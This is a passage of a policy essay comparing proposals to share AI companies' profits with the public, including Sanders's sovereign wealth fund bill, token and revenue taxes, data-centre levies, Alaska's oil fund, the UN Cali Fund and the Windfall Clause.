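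Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill of June 2026, is much more specific. Its official summary describes a 50% tax, payable in shares, on the equity of any company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate it from their AI business, so that the public would own half of the AI business only. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and vote its shares.

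Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American. The bill also allows the money to be spent on health care, education or housing, which would make the payments smaller. In a June survey that Schena (2026) cites, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half the companies' stock.

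The federal government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits. If the public were also entitled to half of the remaining 79%, its total claim would reach 60.5%. Sanders calls the tax one-time, but new companies would owe it on reaching $200 million in sales. A company with $199 million in sales would owe nothing, but with another $1 million its owners would lose half their shares. The Windfall Clause avoids this sudden jump because its rates apply only to additional profit.

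Companies would also have to give the fund half of any shares they issued later, including shares for employees, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). This would make it harder to raise money, which matters a great deal to companies that still spend more than they earn. To sell $10 billion of new shares, a company would have to issue $20 billion worth, so existing owners' stakes would shrink twice as fast.

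### Taxes on revenue, tokens and computing power

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. On 6 August 2026, Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a large AI company would owe the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its AI revenue, which would include some transactions with affiliated companies. A company that sells tokens at their full value would always owe the 3%. The 2% would apply only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the taxed revenue, which might happen if the company gave a chatbot away.

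Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or lower, and they increase as it rises above that level. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as child care, elder care and construction. Linking the rates to unemployment is flawed because unemployment also rises in recessions that have nothing to do with AI. It could raise taxes on AI companies after a banking crisis, and leave them low if displaced workers stopped looking for jobs, since the official unemployment rate does not count such people.

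Anthropic's own plan would wait longer. It proposes different measures for unemployment of 5%, 10% and an "unprecedented" level, Fortune (2026) reported in June, when the rate was 4.3%. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reserves new taxes, wealth funds and equity sharing for the "unprecedented" level. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, which he said was against his economic interest.

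The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that the best base for taxing AI will change over time. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) summarises their proposal and notes that such taxes would reduce the company's own revenue. While people remain the main buyers in the economy, a government can tax the tokens they buy. If AI systems come to use much of the economy's output, a tax on human customers will miss that use, and the government may have to tax computing hardware instead. A hardware tax discourages the investment that produces the gains, so Korinek and Lockwood would reserve it for when little else remains to tax.

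The summary of Sanders's bill cites Anthropic's 2025 post as a proposal for national wealth funds with stakes in AI. But Anthropic listed the idea among others that it thought worth studying, and said they were not necessarily its own positions.

Some American legislators want to tax data centres now. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes Senator Ron Wyden's plan to tax their operators' gross receipts and Representative Andrea Salinas's plan to tax their electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Electricity use is easy to measure, but the tax would be the same whether a kilowatt-hour was used to write spam or to design a drug.

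Leddy also reports economists' objections. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution think a specific tax on AI would slow its adoption and raise less than its supporters hope. They would rather tax capital income more heavily. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours neutral taxes, prefers to tax the profits that result from AI.

### One company, seven charges

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026, when it had $17 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $567 million, shows how differently these charges work. The two equity rows assume that the company is worth $1 trillion, roughly the valuation attached to its planned stock-market listing.

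| Charge | What Anthropic would owe |
| --- | --- |
| 5% levy on revenue | $850 million |
| House bill, 3% of revenue, if all its sales count | $510 million |
| 0.1% of revenue, the rate the UN's biodiversity fund asks for | $17 million |
| 5% of operating profit | nothing |
| Windfall Clause | nothing |
| 5% stake | shares worth $50 billion, no cash |
| 50% stake, as in Sanders's bill | shares worth $500 billion, no cash |

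A revenue levy collects money at once, and revenue is hard to disguise. But it takes the same share of revenue from a company that is losing money as from a highly profitable one. If Anthropic could not raise its prices, the 5% levy would increase its operating loss for the quarter from $567 million to about $1.4 billion. If it could, its customers would pay most of the levy.

A profit share spares companies that are still investing, but it may never collect anything. Companies can move profits to countries with lower taxes or keep spending on research and computers so that no profit appears. Payments under the Windfall Clause would also take a long time to begin, because its threshold is so high.

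With equity, the public gains if the company succeeds later, even if it loses money now. But getting cash from the shares is hard. Sanders's fund would have to pay out 5% of $500 billion, or $25 billion a year, for its Anthropic shares alone. That is more than a third of the company's current annualized revenue, and a company with an operating loss can't easily pay such a dividend. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, suggest selling shares regularly. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

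Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the government. The government would indeed have put in no money, but households that had come to rely on the payments would receive less and might well expect Congress to make up the difference. Prospect warns that the state could end up owning part of companies whose costs run to billions and whose income is only millions. Anthropic now takes in billions but runs an operating loss, so the warning still partly applies.

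### Alaska's oil fund

Supporters of a wealth fund usually point to Alaska. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into the Permanent Fund. The constitution allows the legislature to spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The state has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. The fund now holds over $89 billion, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000.

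Politicians have cut the dividend but have not touched the principal. A state law set the dividend by formula at about half of the fund's average earnings over five years. In 2016, after oil income had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of the money for that year's dividends. Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the legislature has to approve the money each year whatever the formula produces.

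Under a 2018 law the state can draw about 5% of the fund's value a year, which now comes to roughly $4 billion. A $1,000 dividend for each of Alaska's 740,000 or so residents costs at most $740 million, and most of the rest pays for the state government. Some Alaskans call this a raid on their dividend, while others see a sensible use of oil money in a state with no income tax. Sanders's bill lets Congress decide how to distribute the 5%, so the annual payment could shrink in the same way after a few difficult budgets.

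Alaska's fund also differs from Sanders's in what it owns. It invests oil revenue in a wide range of assets around the world, so a fall in the price of oil cuts new deposits but leaves the existing fund largely intact. Sanders's fund would hold only AI shares, so the whole fund would shrink at once if investors lost faith in AI. OpenAI's proposal for diversified investments is closer to the Alaskan model, but it leaves out where the initial money would come from, which is the difficult part.

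### The Cali Fund

In 2024 the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to create the Cali Fund, the closest parallel outside copyright to a levy on AI training. Scientists put the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes into free public databases, and companies use them to develop medicines, cosmetics and seeds. The fund asks these companies to share the proceeds with the countries and communities that look after the species. As with text on the open web, anyone can copy the data, and it is very hard to show how much one sequence added to a product.

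The fund asks for 1% of a company's profit or 0.1% of its revenue. The two amounts are equal when profit is 10% of revenue. On the profit basis, a drug company with a 30% margin would pay three times as much as on the revenue basis, and a company making a loss would pay nothing.

The planning documents for the UN biodiversity fund mentioned $1 billion a year. The fund opened in February 2025, and by October 2026 it had received $7,085, as The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports. The British company Prozomix gave $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM $1,085 and the British start-up TierraViva AI $1,000. Two other companies had pledged another $3,571.

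The main reason is that nobody has to pay. The fund's rules invite governments to pass laws that encourage contributions, but Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said no country had done so. A company that pays while its rivals do not is at a disadvantage. Companies also fear paying twice, because a government might not accept the fund's certificate as proof that they already shared their gains.

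Before the launch, the British government invited AstraZeneca to be a "frontrunner" in committing money, but the company did not take up the offer, according to emails that Carbon Brief obtained. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation objects that the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use genetic data. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, found that the federation had called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

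At the Convention on Biological Diversity's October 2026 meeting in Armenia, governments were still arguing about which revenue companies should pay on. In its *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the COP17 Presidency asked ministers whether a company should pay on its total revenue or could choose to count only the products that use the data. In the draft decision in the convention's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the president kept the rates and requested a study of a charge based on products. Australia faced much the same question with its news levy and narrowed the base to digital advertising. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that the countries will next meet in 2028.

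The draft has a detailed rule for money that has not arrived. The fund could start paying once it held $150 million, over 20,000 times what it had received. It would then divide that sum as follows:

- $67.5 million for indigenous peoples and local communities in developing and transition countries, and $7.5 million for those in developed countries
- $15 million in equal shares for the governments of developing and transition countries
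- $7.5 million for the same governments, with more for those with lower income per person
- $52.5 million for the same governments, according to an index of their biodiversity.

Juliette Landry, of the French think tank IDDRI, cautions that the fund's small receipts do not yet prove that it has failed, since governments could still create stronger incentives. This is fair, but two years without a large contributor is a bad sign for any plan that relies on AI companies to volunteer. The Windfall Clause has somewhat better prospects, because a company that signed it would be bound by it and would pay only after making enormous profits.

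### Leaving, and changing what there is to tax

An AI company could avoid a levy by leaving the country, but that could cost it more than the levy. Suppose it has $100 million in annual revenue there and spends $60 million running its models for local customers. Leaving would not recover what it spent on training, so it makes $40 million a year by staying, and a 5% levy on local revenue takes only $5 million of that. Meta could drop news in Canada and keep its advertising there, but the AI company would have to give up all its local sales. It might still leave to discourage other countries from imposing levies, or if the charge were based on worldwide turnover, as in the proposed European fee of 5 to 7%.

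Charges on computing are much easier to escape. The Tax Foundation warns that ending tax breaks for American data centres could push investment overseas, and a tax on the machines or their electricity would add to that pressure. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) instead proposes a surcharge on model use at the point of sale. France would then tax a French customer's tokens even if the data centre was in Texas.

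A share transfer works only for a government with power over the company itself, which for most leading AI companies means the United States. Sanders's bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters abroad if it kept American management or mostly the same shareholders. The bill does less to keep new companies from starting abroad. A founder who expected to lose half her company once its sales reached $200 million might start it in London or Singapore.

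Private copying levies lost income when people stopped buying the listed devices. A token tax could lose income in a similar way if companies charged for finished work, such as a tax return or a translated book, instead of tokens. A revenue tax handles that change better, but it requires separating AI revenue from other revenue. Once every search result and spreadsheet contains some AI, companies will argue about how much of each sale counts. Sanders's solution, a forced separation within 90 days, would be very hard to carry out in a company that uses the same models in all its products.

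Equity holds up best over time, because a share pays out however the company earns its money. But it covers only the companies in the fund. Suppose an insurer pays an AI company $10 million a year and saves $200 million in wages. A tax on AI revenue or a stake in the AI company reaches the $10 million, but the $200 million goes to the insurer's shareholders and perhaps its customers. If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the windfall may end up in firms like the insurer. That is a good reason to take Patel and Gordon's broader tax on capital seriously.

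### Deals in place of a law

Google obtained its Canadian exemption with a fixed payment, and Australian platforms can cancel their charge by signing private contracts. A similar proposal has appeared in the equity debate. In July, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cited a Financial Times report that Altman had floated the idea of each leading AI company giving the government a 5% stake. At the $1 trillion valuation used above, that is $50 billion per company, a tenth of what Sanders's bill would take.

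According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, President Trump and Altman have indicated that the arrangement would be voluntary. The two law professors, whose own proposal Sanders's bill would put into practice, expect companies to use such stakes to buy off regulation. They predict non-voting shares or revenue-sharing contracts, on privately negotiated terms. A later administration could also cancel the contracts. They call this "corruption" but do not prove the motives that the word implies. Their prediction about the terms is more convincing, because companies rarely volunteer for the conditions that a law would impose.

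A public stake also creates what Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, describes as a regulatory conflict, because the government would profit from companies it has to police. The conflict gets worse as the stake grows. If a regulator stopped the release of a dangerous model and AI shares fell by 10%, Sanders's $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and the next payment would drop by about $100 per person. Every household would have a small reason to oppose the regulator. His bill tries to counter this by requiring the commissioners to promote public safety, but they must also promote the fund's financial solvency.

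A tax on revenue creates the same conflict in a weaker form. At 3%, a product with $10 billion in revenue would bring the Treasury $300 million, which is too little to influence many decisions about safety.

### Large recipients and foreign governments

Big newsrooms receive most of the money from the Canadian fund, and big publishers sign most of the AI content deals. An equal payment to every citizen removes this advantage, since nobody can get more by having more staff or more works. It is also hard to cheat, because the government needs only a list of residents. Alaska's experience suggests that the state budget then becomes the large recipient instead. The House bill would spend its money on job programmes, where construction firms and care providers could lobby for contracts much as publishers lobby over a news fund's formula.

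The risk of trade retaliation depends on which country imposes the tax. The United States can tax its own AI companies without provoking retaliation, but the reaction to Australia's news levy suggests that other countries should expect it. A tax that applies to all sellers from the first dollar is easier to defend in a trade dispute than one with a high threshold that only American companies reach, but it also falls on small local start-ups that the threshold would have protected. A claim of discrimination is weaker if the country's own AI companies support the tax, as Mistral supports a European content levy.

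### Where the comparison with creators breaks down

A publisher that wants money from an AI company can threaten to sue it or to withhold future articles. Most people can do neither, because they hold no copyright that matters to a developer. Their only leverage is political, so they depend on a law requiring payment, or on a company that pays to avoid such a law.

Supporters of sharing AI profits with the whole public often borrow the arguments authors make for being paid. Sanders argues that AI could not exist without humanity's shared knowledge and the work of tens of millions of creators, and *Democratising AI* (2023) likewise treats profit sharing partly as compensation for the labour behind training data. Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the public's shares as some compensation for work that companies took without consent. But under an equal dividend, a novelist whose ten books helped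 to train a model receives the same $1,000 as someone who has written nothing. The dividend may be a fair way to share a common gain, but it doesn't settle her claim to compensation for the use of her books.

Private copying levies also raise far less, about €1 billion a year worldwide, than the $350 billion Sanders's fund would pay out. A collecting society that sets a music tariff slightly too high does little damage, but a badly designed charge on the scale of Sanders's fund could change how much companies invest in AI and where.

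Even so, the payments would be small compared with the losses that some supporters fear. A payment of $1,000 would replace only 2% of the pay from a lost $50,000 job. To pay every American $25,000 a year at the same 5% rate, the fund would need about $170 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. A windfall might one day be that large, but any plan based on the value of today's companies would produce a far smaller fund.

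Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, although developers train on work from all over the world and sell to customers in most of it. If the fund's $350 billion were shared among the world's eight billion or so people, each would get about $43. Under the Windfall Clause, the $488 billion in O'Keefe and colleagues' example would come to $49 each if ten billion people shared it, which is a small sum in Norway but a useful one for a family in Malawi.

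Of the plans described here, only the Windfall Clause and the Cali Fund are meant to send money across borders, and both rely on voluntary contributions from companies. The compulsory plans are national, and governments answer to their own voters. A poorer country could pass its own token tax, but the revenue would depend on its spending on AI, not its needs. If 50 million people spend a total of $50 million a year on AI services, a 3% tax raises three cents a year per person.
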